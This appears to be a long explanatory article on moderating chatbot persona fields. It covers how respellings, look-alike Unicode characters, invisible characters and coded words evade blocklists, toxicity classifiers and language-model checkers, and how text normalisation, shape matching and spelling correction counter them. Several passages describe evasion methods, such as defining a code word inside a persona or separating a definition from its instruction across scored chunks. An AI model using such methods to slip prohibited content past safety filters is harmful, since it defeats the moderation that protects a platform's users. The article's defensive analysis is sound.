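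Old test results can mislead anyone choosing a replacement. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without numbering the versions or publishing a full record of the changes. When other researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49 per cent. A spelling test from the previous year might therefore have been a poor guide to the filter in use.

Some alternatives have similar drawbacks. OpenAI can change the model behind its moderation endpoint without changing the name customers use for it. Detoxify, the most popular open replacement, was trained on Jigsaw's public data. According to its documentation, it scores swearing as toxic whatever the author's tone or intention, which would be a problem on a site with many fictional characters who swear. Hartmann and colleagues recommend open models with clearly numbered versions. A service using such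 a model can run the same spelling tests before each update and see whether the results have changed.

### One respelled word in a long persona

Nearly all of these experiments used short texts. HateCheck's statements average nine words, and the tweets in Gröndahl and colleagues' data average 20. A full Character.AI definition of 32,000 characters contains nearly 6,000 words, so one respelled word is a tiny part of it.

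The nearest evidence is a test in which Gröndahl and colleagues added 10 to 50 common words to each hateful text (last row of their first table). This lowered the character-based classifiers' scores from 0.75 to about 0.49, more than any of the spelling changes did. Reading characters had helped those classifiers recognise altered words, but it did not protect them from harmless text around the words. Training on padded examples brought the scores back to between 0.68 and 0.72.

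The effect depended on the classifier's non-hateful training examples. One word-based classifier's score fell only from 0.50 to 0.48 because most of its non-hateful examples were offensive tweets, which everyday words did not resemble. By contrast, a gambling filter's acceptable examples would mostly be ordinary personas, so adding harmless paragraphs would help a gambling persona pass, as padding does for spam.

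To see how length and spelling combine, suppose a classifier gives "casino" 9 points and every other word 0, then flags a text if the average per word is at least 0.5. Suppose also that it only half recognises "cas1no" and gives it 4.5 points.

| Length of text checked | Average with "casino" | Average with "cas1no" |
|---|---|---|
| 9 words | 1.0, flagged | 0.5, flagged |
| 15 words | 0.6, flagged | 0.3, missed |
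| 300 words | 0.03, missed | 0.015, missed |

In the 300-word persona, the respelling makes no difference because the filter would miss the normal word too. Splitting the persona into 15-word pieces would catch "casino" but not "cas1no". Real classifiers can give much more weight to an important word than a plain average does, so harmless text should lower their scores less than it does here. But if a filter only partly recognises a respelled word, the score starts closer to the threshold, and harmless text around the word can more easily push it below.

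Some classifiers process only the start of a long text. Perspective scores the first 501 characters of each input, which is less than 2 per cent of a full Character.AI definition. Hartmann and colleagues say its published documentation omits this limit. A service that submitted the whole definition in one request would get a score for the opening lines and might assume it covered everything. Jigsaw trained its byte-based model on at most 512 bytes at a time, which is about 500 English letters but only around 170 Chinese characters, which normally take three bytes each.

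Scoring a long field in overlapping pieces avoids these limits and keeps suspicious sentences whole, but it makes a false alarm more likely. Even without overlap, a full definition makes about 64 pieces of 501 characters. If each harmless piece has a 0.5 per cent chance of being flagged, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.995⁶⁴, or about 27 per cent. So a false alarm rate that is acceptable for single comments could be far too high for whole personas.

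None of these experiments measured how well a classifier finds altered spelling in a long persona, but a service could test this itself. It could add a sentence promoting a casino to each of 1,000 acceptable personas, near the beginning in some and near the end in others. It would test each persona twice, first with "casino" spelled normally and then with the spelling altered. If the filter missed both spellings equally often, the service should first change how it divides the text. If it missed mainly the altered spelling, more training on altered examples would be a better first step.

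## Why are coded words harder to catch than misspellings?

A misspelling such as "cassino" is one letter away from "casino", so a program can trace it back. "Bakery", the coded word in the earlier example, differs from "casino" in five of its six letters. The innocent word "basin" is closer, at two changes. A spelling rule loose enough to match "bakery" to "casino" would also match most other short words to it.

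Classifiers that read characters or bytes don't solve this either, because only the people who share the code know its second meaning.

A company that learns "bakery" is code for a casino can add the word to its blocklist, but most people who write about bakeries mean actual bakeries. Suppose 10,000 personas on a site mention a bakery, and 50 of them use the word as code. The blocklist would catch those 50 but also flag the other 9,950, so 199 of every 200 flags would be wrong.

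### Altered hashtags on Instagram

By 2014 Instagram had blocked searches for some hashtags that promoted eating disorders and put warnings on others. In a 2016 paper, Chancellor and colleagues at Georgia Tech studied how users responded. They started from nine related hashtags that Instagram had not banned, collected posts for 30 days, and used the most popular tags in those posts to find more. They ended up with over two million posts.

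Most users who avoided the restrictions did so by respelling the hashtags. In *Characterizing Online Community Practices with Orthographic Variation*, Stewart and colleagues (2017) analysed the same collection and counted 672 altered spellings of 17 restricted hashtags, or about 40 for each. In 51 per cent of the posts, users included at least one altered spelling and none of the original tags, so a filter that looked only for the originals would have missed those posts.

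The researchers could find these spellings because each one resembled the word it replaced. They searched for tags that kept certain letters in the same order, and people then checked the matches. That search would not have found the singer's name that some chatbot creators use to signal the same subject.

The restrictions seem to have backfired. According to Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016), the altered tags gave users more content to view and engage with. Posts under those tags also mentioned self-harm, isolation and suicidal thoughts more often than posts from the wider community of people with eating disorders. This doesn't prove that the restrictions made anyone's condition worse, since the people most committed to the subject may have been the most willing to learn new tags.

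Chancellor and colleagues proposed letting people search for the tags but first showing them links to support organisations, or suggesting tags about recovery. A chatbot site could do the same with its search box, but it would still have to decide what to do about the personas themselves.

### Harmless users who write in code

Many people who use altered or coded tags are not promoting anything harmful. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2024), a study of eating-disorder content on TikTok, lists ten tags that its researchers classed as ways of avoiding moderation. Users added these tags 636 times in all, and in at least 337 cases they also added the ordinary recovery tag. *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* (2024) used GPT-4 to summarise the descriptions of videos with such tags, and most of the summaries were about recovery or raising awareness.

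Neither result establishes what the videos contained, because GPT-4 summarised only the descriptions, and someone promoting an eating disorder could add a recovery tag to disguise the content. But a service that treated every such tag as a violation would probably remove a lot of material from people trying to get better.

In *How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok*, Klug, Steen and Yurechko (2023) found that creators used algospeak to keep harmless videos from being wrongly removed or quietly shown to fewer people. The researchers searched TikTok for 70 known algospeak terms, then interviewed 19 creators in June and July 2022. The creators made videos about subjects such as sex education, autism, race, and gay and lesbian life.

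One creator of educational videos about sexual assault had a video removed for harassment because it contained the written word "harassment". The video stayed up when the creator partly disguised the word. Another creator avoided the word "white" when discussing race and felt unable to use it even to name a favourite colour. Several had learned by trial and error which words seemed to cause trouble.

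The creators also thought that TikTok soon recognised words containing a digit or punctuation mark, while entirely new words could work for some time. One estimated that algospeak succeeded about 90 per cent of the time. But TikTok does come to recognise new words. When the researchers searched for the 70 terms, three brought up only a reminder of the rules or a helpline number. Klug said in *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media* that "the platform learns" and users then move on to something else.

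These are the creators' own theories about a system they couldn't inspect, and the researchers chose to interview these creators because they used algospeak. The interviews therefore can't show how often TikTok removes harmless videos or how well algospeak prevents it, but they do explain why someone posting a harmless video might use coded words.

The same thing could easily happen with persona fields. If a site rejects the word "suicide", someone writing a supportive character for bereaved people may use a coded word instead. In email, a respelling was strong evidence of spam because hardly anyone except spammers used it. A coded word is much weaker evidence of harm when recovery groups and campaigners also use it, and every wrongful rejection gives another harmless user a reason to adopt it.

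### Seven ways to disguise a sentence

Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, compared coded words directly with other disguises. They chose COVID-19 misinformation partly because claims about COVID-19 are fairly easy to check.

The researchers wrote 20 false statements of 10 to 15 words each, such as a claim that wearing a mask starves the brain of oxygen. GPT-4o picked out the six words in each statement that most strongly marked it as misinformation. For each of seven kinds of disguise, a researcher then made five versions of every statement, replacing from one to five of those words, starting with the most important. This produced 700 altered statements (20 × 5 × 7).

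Seven language models then judged whether each statement contained misinformation. In a second task, they tried to restore the original words, and the researchers counted an answer as correct if it was at least 95 per cent similar to the original.

The table gives the results for GPT-4o-mini. The fractions come from fitting a smooth curve to the scores.

| Disguise | Words replaced before it missed half the statements | Words replaced before it failed to restore half |
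|---|---|---|
| Respelling that is not a real word | More than 5 | More than 5 |
| Similar-sounding spelling | More than 5 | More than 5 |
| Paraphrase | 4.4 | 0.8 |
| Abbreviation | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Respelling that makes another real word | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Emoji | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| Code word | 2.7 | 0.8 |

Code words hid the misinformation with the fewest replacements. GPT-4o-mini missed 80 per cent of statements containing four code words, but still flagged more than 80 per cent of those with five words respelled as non-words. The figure of 2.7 replacements for code words is a little uncertain, because a table in the paper's appendix gives 3.7 for the same model. Even at 3.7, code words would need fewer replacements than any other disguise in the table.

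But code words also obscured the meaning fastest. When a statement contained just one, GPT-4o-mini restored the original word in only 40 per cent of cases. It did much better with respellings, which fits the earlier evidence that models tolerate typing errors. Paraphrases scored as badly as code words in the table, but the test was too strict for them, because a model that understood a paraphrase could still fail by answering with a synonym of the original word.

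### The point at which readers lose the meaning

Fillies and colleagues describe this trade-off with a threshold they call Majority Understandable Modulation. It is the amount of alteration beyond which most of the intended readers can no longer follow the text. They model the share of readers who understand as

share who understand = 1 / (1 + e^(α(d − β))),

where d is the number of words replaced, β is the number at which half the readers still understand, and α sets how steeply understanding falls. If β is 3 and α is 1.5, then 95 per cent understand a text with one replaced word, 50 per cent understand it with three, and 5 per cent with five. Readers who share more background with the writer have a higher β, because they can cope with more code.

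A writer who wants to avoid detection needs a text that readers understand and the filter misses. Suppose readers understand 90, 70 and 30 per cent of texts with one, two and three coded words, while the filter flags 80, 40 and 20 per cent of them. If being understood and being flagged are independent, the share that readers understand and the filter misses is 0.9 × 0.2 = 18 per cent with one coded word, 42 per cent with two and 24 per cent with three, so two would suit the writer best.

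Well before code words hid half the statements from GPT-4o-mini, an outsider would usually have been unable to say what the words stood for. The model could still flag many of these statements because the rest of the sentence revealed the subject. Fillies and colleagues conclude that detecting a violation and recovering its exact meaning depend on partly different clues. A checker may therefore detect a problem in a persona without being able to decode it.

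The more capable models were not better at catching code words. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast both missed half the statements after about 1.7 code words and GPT-4o after 2.0, while the small Llama 3.1 8B reached that point after 2.7. This may be because the instructions told the models to judge only the statement itself. Once a code word replaces "mask", the sentence may no longer make a false claim about masks if the model takes it literally.

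Another possibility is that the smaller models flagged more statements overall, true or false. All 700 statements began as misinformation, so the experiment can't measure how often a model would have flagged a true one.

The experiment has several other limits as evidence about persona fields. The researchers made up the code words, so no community had used them and the models could not have learned them from earlier conversations online. Language models also stood in for human readers. This matters less for persona fields than for social media, because a persona field's main reader is also a language model, but a chatbot can act on a coded word without restoring the exact original. The 20 statements were all in English and on one subject, and companies have since released more capable models than any of the seven tested.

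### Finding a code from the words around it

When people use a coded word in place of a forbidden one, it tends to appear in the same kinds of sentence. Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Euphemism Detection and Identification for Content Moderation*, used this to find codes that moderators didn't yet know. In the casino example, their method would work as follows:

1. The program takes a large collection of posts and further trains BERT on them, so that BERT learns how people on that site write.
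2. It finds every sentence that contains a known gambling word and blanks the word out, as in "I lost two hundred pounds at the ___ last night".
3. It asks BERT to fill each gap. If no known gambling word is among BERT's five best guesses, the sentence is too vague to be useful and the program discards it. "Why is it so hard to find a ___?" would probably go at this stage.
4. For every other word in BERT's vocabulary, it adds up the probability of that word across the remaining gaps. Words with high totals are possible codes.

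Suppose two gaps remain. BERT gives "bakery" a probability of 0.04 in the first and 0.06 in the second, while "library" gets 0.001 in each. The totals are 0.1 and 0.002, so "bakery" goes near the top of the list for a moderator to examine.

Zhu and colleagues tried this on 1.3 million Reddit posts about drugs and online drug markets, and checked the results against a list of slang from the US Drug Enforcement Administration. Five of the program's top ten candidates were on the list, as were 36 of its top 100. Its actual accuracy was somewhat higher, because some of the candidates counted as mistakes were real slang missing from the list. Four of the top ten were right for posts about weapons, and seven of the top ten for posts about sex.

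The program was less successful at working out what each code meant. It first discarded sentences in which the word seemed to have its ordinary meaning. A second classifier then guessed the hidden word in each remaining sentence, and the program chose the most common guess. It identified the right drug from 33 possibilities 20 per cent of the time, and the right answer for weapons and sex about a third of the time. Random guessing would have been right between 3 and 11 per cent of the time.

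A single persona contains far too little text for this method, since it might mention the bakery only twice. The method's second classifier was right only 24 per cent of the time on individual sentences about drugs, so its guesses had to be combined across many sentences to make up for the errors. Zhu and colleagues note that even human experts often can't tell what a euphemism refers to from one sentence.

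A platform could pool its personas instead. The smallest collection in the experiment had about 311,000 posts, and Character.AI has millions of characters. If several hundred creators used "bakery" for a casino, the word might well stand out. But a code that one person invented for a private character would have almost no effect on BERT's predictions.

The method can also suggest only single words that are already in BERT's vocabulary, so it would miss "warm rolls" as a name for free chips, as well as any invented word. A persona author could choose such a name without meaning to evade the check. In early trials on hate speech, the method produced many false matches, apparently because people used slurs loosely and in place of ordinary swear words. Fiction might cause similar false matches, since characters can drink, bet and lose money in a fantasy tavern as well as in a casino.

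### Asking a language model about a code

A code may have appeared in a language model's training data, in which case a service could ask the model what the code means. Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues (2023) tested this in *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* using dog whistles, expressions that sound ordinary to most people but send a second message to a particular group. For example, some antisemitic speakers use "cosmopolitan" to mean "Jewish".

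The researchers compiled a glossary of 340 dog whistles and asked GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, what each one meant. They varied how much help they gave the model in the question.

| Help in the question | Answers that gave the hidden meaning |
|---|---|
| None | 8.5% |
| The word "secretly" | 29.6% |
| A definition of dog whistles | 43.7% |
| Both | 54.3% |

GPT-3 gave the hidden meaning of 80 per cent of the dog whistles at least once across 12 versions of the question. It had evidently learned something about most of them but often didn't mention it unless the question suggested a secret meaning. A model told only to check whether a persona breaks the rules may miss a code that it could explain if asked directly.

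GPT-3 did worse on codes from the internet, giving the right meaning in 29 per cent of its answers, compared with 56 per cent for expressions from politics and other formal settings. When the researchers asked it to list dog whistles without naming any, it produced 69 per cent of the formal ones in their glossary but only 13 per cent of the online ones. It did particularly badly on codes hostile to transgender people. Mendelsohn and colleagues suggest this may be because many of those codes are recent, use emoji, and appear in screen names and profile descriptions instead of posts. Screen names and profile descriptions are also the places most like a persona field, since they contain a few words of self-description with no conversation around them.

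The researchers told GPT-3 which expression to explain in all the questions about meaning. A service checking a persona has to notice the expression first. Mendelsohn and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could do this with only five dog whistles. It found and explained two and was partly right about the other three.

Current models would very probably do better than GPT-3, though some of the improvement on this glossary could come from memorization, because it has been on the web since 2023. A code that appeared last month would be a fairer test.

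Toxicity classifiers were little help in catching dog whistles. The researchers filled in 237 hateful sentence templates from HateCheck with the ordinary name of a group, a slur or a dog whistle. On average, Perspective gave the versions with dog whistles much lower toxicity scores than the others, even though the rest of the sentence was the same.

Once moderators know a code, they can tell the model what it means. *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (2024) gave a model the hidden meaning of a dog whistle and asked which of several sentences used it that way. A service could do this with a single persona by explaining that some users call a casino "the bakery" and asking whether "bakery" means casino in this persona. The paper also tried the reverse, giving a model several sentences that contained a dog whistle and asking what it meant. To do that, a service would need several personas that used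 the same code.

### Slang that changes with the conversation

Sometimes a model knows an expression but can't tell how the speaker means it. In *Understanding Gen Alpha's Digital Language*, Mehta and Giunchiglia (2025) collected 100 expressions used by children born since 2010. One is "let him cook", which players can say to encourage someone who is building something impressive in a game or to mock someone who is about to lose. A reader can tell which is meant only from the messages before and after.

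Mehta and Giunchiglia tested GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Llama 3 on these expressions, along with 24 children aged 11 to 14, 18 parents and 12 professional moderators. They found significant gaps in the models' understanding, including of harassment that looked like friendly slang. Mehta's age gave her an advantage over most researchers in this field, as she was about to start ninth grade when she presented the paper, according to 404 Media's *AI Models and Parents Don’t Understand ‘Let Him Cook’*. Mendelsohn and colleagues, by contrast, were outsiders to nearly all the groups whose codes they studied, and those groups had little reason to help them.

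A persona field usually lacks the replies that would show how people took a remark. If a character's greeting includes "let him cook", a checker can't see whether people laughed at the man she was talking about or thanked her for supporting him. The character's description may help, because authors often state a character's attitude outright. A line like "She mocks new players until they quit" would show that she meant the remark as mockery.

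### Can a persona field explain its own code?

On social media, a code works only if readers already know it. Fillies and colleagues point out that inventing a code and teaching it to an audience takes time and effort. Someone writing a persona has a much easier task if the only reader that matters is a language model, which will process whatever they put in the field.

The studies above did not test codes in saved personas, but their results suggest how some codes could get past checks there. If the chatbot's model learned a code from its training text, the persona's author doesn't need to explain it, and a checker that is an older or smaller model may miss it because it never learned the code. Established slang is the most likely to work this way, but it is also the easiest for a company to collect and add to its checks.

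If the model doesn't know the code and the field doesn't explain it, the instruction will probably fail. If "bakery" means a casino, a chatbot told to recommend the bakery and its warm rolls is likely to talk about bread. GPT-4o-mini's 40 per cent success with a single made-up code word suggests that it might sometimes guess correctly, but the sentences in that test contained plenty of clues about masks and viruses. An unexplained code can still reach human visitors. Someone who knows it can find the character by its name and then ask about gambling in plain words.

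The author could also define the code in the field, for instance by writing that the bakery in this story has roulette tables and that visitors place bets with warm rolls. A capable model would very probably follow this. Models in an earlier experiment could name a cygnet from the description "a young swan", and the prompts in *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* also rely on a model's ability to apply a meaning it has just been given.

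But defining a code word in the persona field also gives the checker more text to examine. A blocklist that contains only "casino" would miss a definition that mentions "roulette" and "bets", but a classifier trained on gambling personas could flag it. In this respect, a private code is easier to catch in a persona field than on social media, where the explanation is usually outside the text that the platform's filter checks.

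The checker has to process the definition and the instruction together, which conflicts with the earlier advice to split a long field into pieces. If the definition is in the second paragraph and the instruction to recommend the bakery is in the fortieth, a checker that scores each piece separately could easily pass the definition, which only describes a room with roulette tables. The instruction would look like an advertisement for bread. The same can happen if a filter checks each field separately, since Character.AI's model receives all the fields together.

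A visitor could also define the code in the first message by telling the character what the bakery really is. The saved text would then contain no definition for a check to find, so the service would have to catch the code in the visitor's message or the chatbot's reply.

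## How much does it help to clean up the text before checking it?

Cleaning a text can undo many changes to individual letters, so that a blocklist or classifier receives ordinary words. This takes several steps, because look-alike letters, digits used as letters and typing mistakes each need a different repair. Cleaning can't reveal the meaning of coded words, such as "the bakery" for a casino.

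Suppose someone disguises the sentence "Play roulette for free chips at the bakery" in six ways. They type a wide P from a Japanese keyboard, insert a zero-width space, drop a t, use a Cyrillic е in "free", put a digit in "chips", and use "bakery" as code for a casino.

| Step | Text after the step | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ｐlay rou·lete for frеe ch1ps at the bakery | |
| Unicode normalisation (NFKC) | Play rou·lete for frеe ch1ps at the bakery | Replaces the wide P |
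| Removal of invisible characters | Play roulete for frеe ch1ps at the bakery | Deletes the zero-width space |
| Mixed-script check | Play roulete for frеe ch1ps at the bakery | Flags "free" but changes nothing |
| Look-alike mapping | Play roulete for free ch1ps at the bakery | Replaces the Cyrillic е |
| Digit decoding | Play roulete for free chips at the bakery | Turns 1 into i |
| Spelling correction | Play roulette for free chips at the bakery | Adds the missing t |

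A blocklist containing "roulette" or "free chips" would now find a match. Cleanup leaves "bakery" unchanged because it was already spelled correctly. A classifier might still guess what it means from the word "roulette" nearby. But if the text had been "Try the warm rolls at the bakery", cleanup would not have changed anything.

### Why NFKC leaves Cyrillic letters alone

Unicode, the standard that assigns each character a number, includes several versions of many letters and digits, such as wide letters, superscripts and mathematical bold. NFKC (Normalization Form KC) replaces most of these with the ordinary version. According to the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026), NFKC first splits characters into simpler equivalents, so that a joined "ﬁ" becomes "f" and "i", and then puts accents back on their letters.

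NFKC merges two characters only if Unicode treats them as forms of the same character. The wide P and the ordinary P are both the Latin letter P, but the Cyrillic е and the Latin e belong to different alphabets. Some look-alikes even stand for different sounds, such as the Cyrillic р, which sounds like r. If NFKC turned every such letter into a Latin one, ordinary Russian words would become a mix of the two alphabets.

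When Creanga and Dinu applied NFKC to text containing homoglyphs, their detector of AI-written text missed as many samples as before. Mapping the homoglyphs to Latin letters, as described earlier, prevented nearly all of these misses. NFKC alone therefore gives a company no protection against Cyrillic homoglyphs.

NFKC also has no effect on unaccented English letters and ordinary digits, so "ch1ps" and "roulete" stay as they are.

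NFKC can damage harmless text too. In a recipe persona, "1¼ cups" would become "11⁄4 cups", and a maths tutor's "2⁵" would become "25". The Unicode Consortium warns against applying NFKC blindly to arbitrary text. It compares NFKC to changing capitals to lower case, which can help identify a text's core meaning but isn't always appropriate.

### Invisible characters that have a purpose

NFKC doesn't remove zero-width spaces, so a service needs a separate step for invisible characters. The simplest method is to delete them all. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), which describes another detector of AI-written text, deletes every character in Unicode's "format" category, including zero-width characters and marks that control text direction.

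However, some of these characters affect what people see. The pirate flag emoji, which Captain Mara might well use in her greeting, consists of a black flag, an invisible joiner, and a skull and crossbones. Without the joiner, it appears as two separate pictures.

Deleting invisible characters can also change a word's meaning or appearance. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (Unicode Technical Standard 39, 2025) gives a Persian example in which the same letters mean "names" without an invisible non-joiner and "a letter" with one. In Sinhala, the name "Sri Lanka" looks wrong without its invisible joiner.

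The standard allows joiners in usernames and similar identifiers only where the writing system needs them. A chatbot service could similarly keep a joiner inside a Persian word or between two emoji, and flag one between two Latin letters, where it rarely has a purpose. But people sometimes paste invisible characters from web pages without knowing it, so a single one is weak evidence of evasion.

### The look-alike table in Standard 39

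Standard 39 includes a table of look-alike characters and a way to compare two strings using it. A program produces what the standard calls a skeleton for each string:

1. It separates accents from their letters.
2. It deletes characters that normally display nothing.
3. It replaces each remaining character with the one that represents its group of look-alikes.
4. It separates any accents again, in case the replacements introduced new ones.

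If two strings have the same skeleton, they probably look alike. The word "paypal" has the same skeleton whether its a's are Latin or Cyrillic. A service could compute skeletons for the words in its blocklist and compare them with the skeletons of the words in a persona.

A skeleton is not always a readable word, though. The table treats the digit 1 as a look-alike of the letter l, so "ch1ps" becomes "chlps", which doesn't match "chips". The same rule correctly matches "c1ub" with "club". The Unicode Consortium says programs should use skeletons only for comparison and "definitely not" to normalise identifiers. The mapping step in the example above therefore replaces only letters from other alphabets and leaves the digits for later.

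It also matters whether a program applies NFKC or the look-alike table first. In *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, the developer paultendo gives the example of the long s (ſ), which appears in old printed books. It looks like an f, so the look-alike table maps it to f, but NFKC turns it into s. A program that mapped look-alikes first would change "caſino" to "cafino", and NFKC could not repair it. Applying NFKC first produces "casino". After NFKC, a program needs only about 600 of the table's roughly 6,565 entries to catch imitations of Latin letters and digits.

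paultendo recommends rejecting any username that still contains a look-alike character after NFKC normalization. The same rule in a persona field would reject almost any text in Russian.

### Recovering letters from their shapes

A program can also compare the shapes of characters instead of relying on a fixed table. In *Text Processing Like Humans Do*, Eger, Şahin and colleagues (2019) drew each character as a 24-by-24-pixel image and replaced unusual characters with the ordinary letter or punctuation mark that looked most similar.

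The test used text in which another program had randomly replaced letters with similar ones. Six volunteers recovered at least 93 per cent of the characters even when the program was set to replace 80 per cent of them. But with only 10 per cent replaced, a toxic-comment classifier gave about a quarter of the toxic comments a lower toxicity score than it had given the original versions.

Shape matching worked very well when the only change was an added accent. For one insulting comment, the classifier's total score across six kinds of toxicity fell from 3.29 to 0.11 after the program added accents to a few letters, and shape matching raised it to 3.57. It worked less well when the replacements were more varied, raising the score of one such version of the comment from 0.82 to only 1.69.

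The method slightly lowered performance on unaltered English text because it also replaced genuine foreign characters. Removing accents can even create an offensive word, as when the Spanish *año* ("year") becomes *ano* ("anus").

### Detecting mixed scripts

A Cyrillic letter is normal in a Russian word and suspicious in an English one. A script check therefore looks for words that combine alphabets. Standard 39 lists the scripts in which people use each character and finds the scripts that all the characters in a string have in common. For the disguised word in the example, that gives

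scripts(frеe) = {Latin} ∩ {Latin} ∩ {Cyrillic} ∩ {Latin} = ∅.

The result is empty, so the word mixes scripts. The check has to come before look-alike mapping, which would remove the evidence.

The mixed-script check misses digits used in place of letters, because digits belong to every script. "Circ1e" counts as an entirely Latin word. The check also misses words written completely in another alphabet, such as "scope" spelled with Cyrillic look-alikes for all its letters. A service could look for such words by comparing skeletons, but the Unicode Consortium warns that this is likely to flag many legitimate words. A look-alike word is more suspicious in an English sentence than in Russian text.

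Some legitimate text mixes scripts within a word or name. Japanese regularly combines three scripts and often adds Latin letters, so Standard 39 allows that combination even at a strict setting. It allows Latin with Cyrillic or Greek only at its looser settings, as in the name "Toys-Я-Us" or the Russian compound "PDF-файл" ("PDF file"). A service that checked the parts on either side of a hyphen separately would accept both examples.

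### Reading digits as letters

A digit can stand for more than one letter. For example, 1 can mean i or l, so a program has to try both, which turns "ch1ps" into "chips" and "chlps". A word with three digits that each have two readings produces 2³ = 8 candidates. The program can compare them all with the blocklist and ignore any that don't match.

A decoder that replaces digits with letters should do so only in words that contain both, because otherwise it turns "born in 1990" into nonsense. It will still decode names such as R2-D2, but the check will wrongly flag them only if one of the possible readings is a forbidden word.

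Spaced-out letters are riskier to repair. If a service removes all spaces to catch "b e t", it will also find "bet" in "club etiquette". Once the spaces are gone, it can't restrict the search to whole words, so "alphabet" matches too. The service can avoid both mistakes by joining only runs of single letters.

A different approach is to detect disguised words without decoding them. Huertas-García, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2023), in *Countering Malicious Content Moderation Evasion in Online Social Networks*, trained a language model to do this in English, Spanish, French, Italian and German. A program took ordinary sentences and disguised up to five of the most important words in each by replacing letters with symbols, inserting punctuation or swapping syllables. The model learned to mark each disguised word and name the technique.

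The model's overall F1 score was 0.88, with 0.90 on news commentary and 0.87 on Wikipedia text. Huertas-García and colleagues think that web addresses, code and formulas may have caused some of the difficulty. Instruction files for coding agents contain a lot of such text. The score may be lower on spellings that people invent, because the same program produced the disguises for both training and testing.

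The model also can't tell whether the disguised word breaks a rule. A character called "Z3r0" would look disguised but be perfectly acceptable.

### Correcting spelling before classification

Simple spelling correctors compare each word with a dictionary, while better ones also use the rest of the sentence. *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) describes a small neural network placed in front of a classifier to guess the intended words. The network's input for each word was the first letter, the last letter and an unordered set of the letters in between, so "roulette" and "ruolette" had the same input. The network also used the surrounding words to choose between possible corrections.

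They tested it on a BERT classifier that sorted film reviews into positive and negative. A program searched for changes inside words that would make the classifier misclassify the reviews. The table shows the percentage of reviews classified correctly. Random guessing would get about half right.

| Protection | Normal text | One character changed | Two characters changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3 | 45.8 | 24.6 |
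| Training on misspellings that had fooled the classifier | 89.6 | 47.0 | 20.2 |
| Ordinary spell checker | 89.0 | 67.0 | 55.0 |
| Word recognition | 88.3 | 75.0 | 68.0 |

Word recognition helped far more than training the classifier on misspellings, and it cost only 2 points on normal text.

A less accurate corrector gave better protection than the most accurate one. The version in the table replaced any word it couldn't identify with "a". In a separate test, it got 10.6 per cent of words wrong, compared with 6.9 per cent for a version that consulted a second network with a larger vocabulary. But with one character changed, classification accuracy was 75 per cent with the first version and 73 per cent with the second.

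Pruthi and colleagues attribute this to what they call sensitivity. If 100 misspellings of a word lead to 30 different outputs, the sensitivity is 30 per cent, and someone trying to fool the classifier has 30 distinct inputs to try. Sensitivity was about 11 per cent for the version that wrote "a", 15 per cent for the one with the second network, and 30 per cent for one that left unknown words unchanged.

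However, replacing unknown words with "a" would be a poor choice for persona fields. A film review usually contains several words that reveal the writer's opinion, so losing one may not matter. But in a persona, a respelled "casino" may be the only sign of gambling, and the replacement would remove it.

Replacing unknown words with "a" would also delete unusual names. Pruthi and colleagues tested word recognition on 200 pairs of sentences, where a classifier had to judge whether the two sentences meant the same thing. Replacing unknown words with "a" reduced accuracy on normal text from 89 to 84 per cent, and the network had changed some correctly spelled names. Leaving unknown words alone kept accuracy at 89 per cent, and the classifier still got 84.5 per cent right with one character changed, compared with 60 per cent without protection. A site with many fictional characters would probably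 do better leaving unknown words alone.

Spelling correction causes other mistakes in fiction. A corrector whose dictionary lacks the surname "Wagner" might change it to "wager". It might also change "bairn", Scots for "child", to "barn", and Captain Mara's "yer" to "her". Most of these changes would have little effect on a gambling filter, but "wager" could cause a false alarm.

Spelling correctors can also miss real violations. If someone writes "free chops" instead of "free chips", a dictionary check won't catch the error because both words are in the dictionary. A program would have to use context, such as a mention of a roulette table, and even then "chops" might be the intended word if the character works in a restaurant.

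### Giving similar spellings the same code

If a misspelling could come from more than one word, a corrector has to guess. In *Robust Encodings*, Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020) avoided some of these guesses by giving words with similar spellings the same code. For example, "aut" could be a misspelling of "at" or "aunt", but if both words have the same code, it doesn't matter which one the writer meant.

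They grouped 100,000 common English words this way. A misspelling received the code of the most common word it could have come from, and strings that resembled no known word all shared one code. They then trained and tested BERT on the codes instead of the original words.

Replacing words with codes before classifying the text requires a compromise. If all words had the same code, misspellings would make no difference, but the classifier would learn nothing. If each word had its own code, a misspelling could easily change the code. Jones and colleagues tried to group words that are easily confused while keeping common words apart.

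The codes also let the researchers calculate the worst possible result, which is usually impractical because there are so many possible misspellings. With one change allowed in each word, "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 versions. But for 66 per cent of the film reviews in the test, all the versions produced the same codes. Most of the other reviews produced only a few combinations of codes, so the researchers could test every one.

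The next table shows average accuracy across six language tasks, including judging film reviews and deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. Pruthi and colleagues designed the typo corrector.

| System | Normal text | Misspelled text |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2 | 6.6 |
| BERT trained on random misspellings too | 83.1 | 12.2 |
| Typo corrector and BERT | 78.2 | 35.3 |
| Shared codes and BERT | 76.1 | 71.3 |

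The 71.3 per cent is a guaranteed minimum for these test texts and the kinds of misspelling allowed. The other three figures come from a limited search for harmful misspellings, so a more thorough search could lower them. The shared codes lowered accuracy on normal text by 10 points, but misspellings could then lower it by at most another 5.

The guarantee covers only one change per word, and the change can't affect the first or last character. It covers swapped, missing and extra letters, but not coded words. It also doesn't cover digits or Cyrillic letters, so those would need decoding first.

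A 10-point loss is a serious drawback for a persona filter. If "chips" and "chops" shared a code, the filter would have more trouble distinguishing a casino from a butcher's shop. Most invented names would probably share the code for unknown words. The method might still be useful as a second check alongside a classifier that receives the original spelling.

### Using the difference as a signal

A service can check both the original and the cleaned text and record what changed. This keeps the evidence from respelled words, which was so useful to Graham's spam filter.

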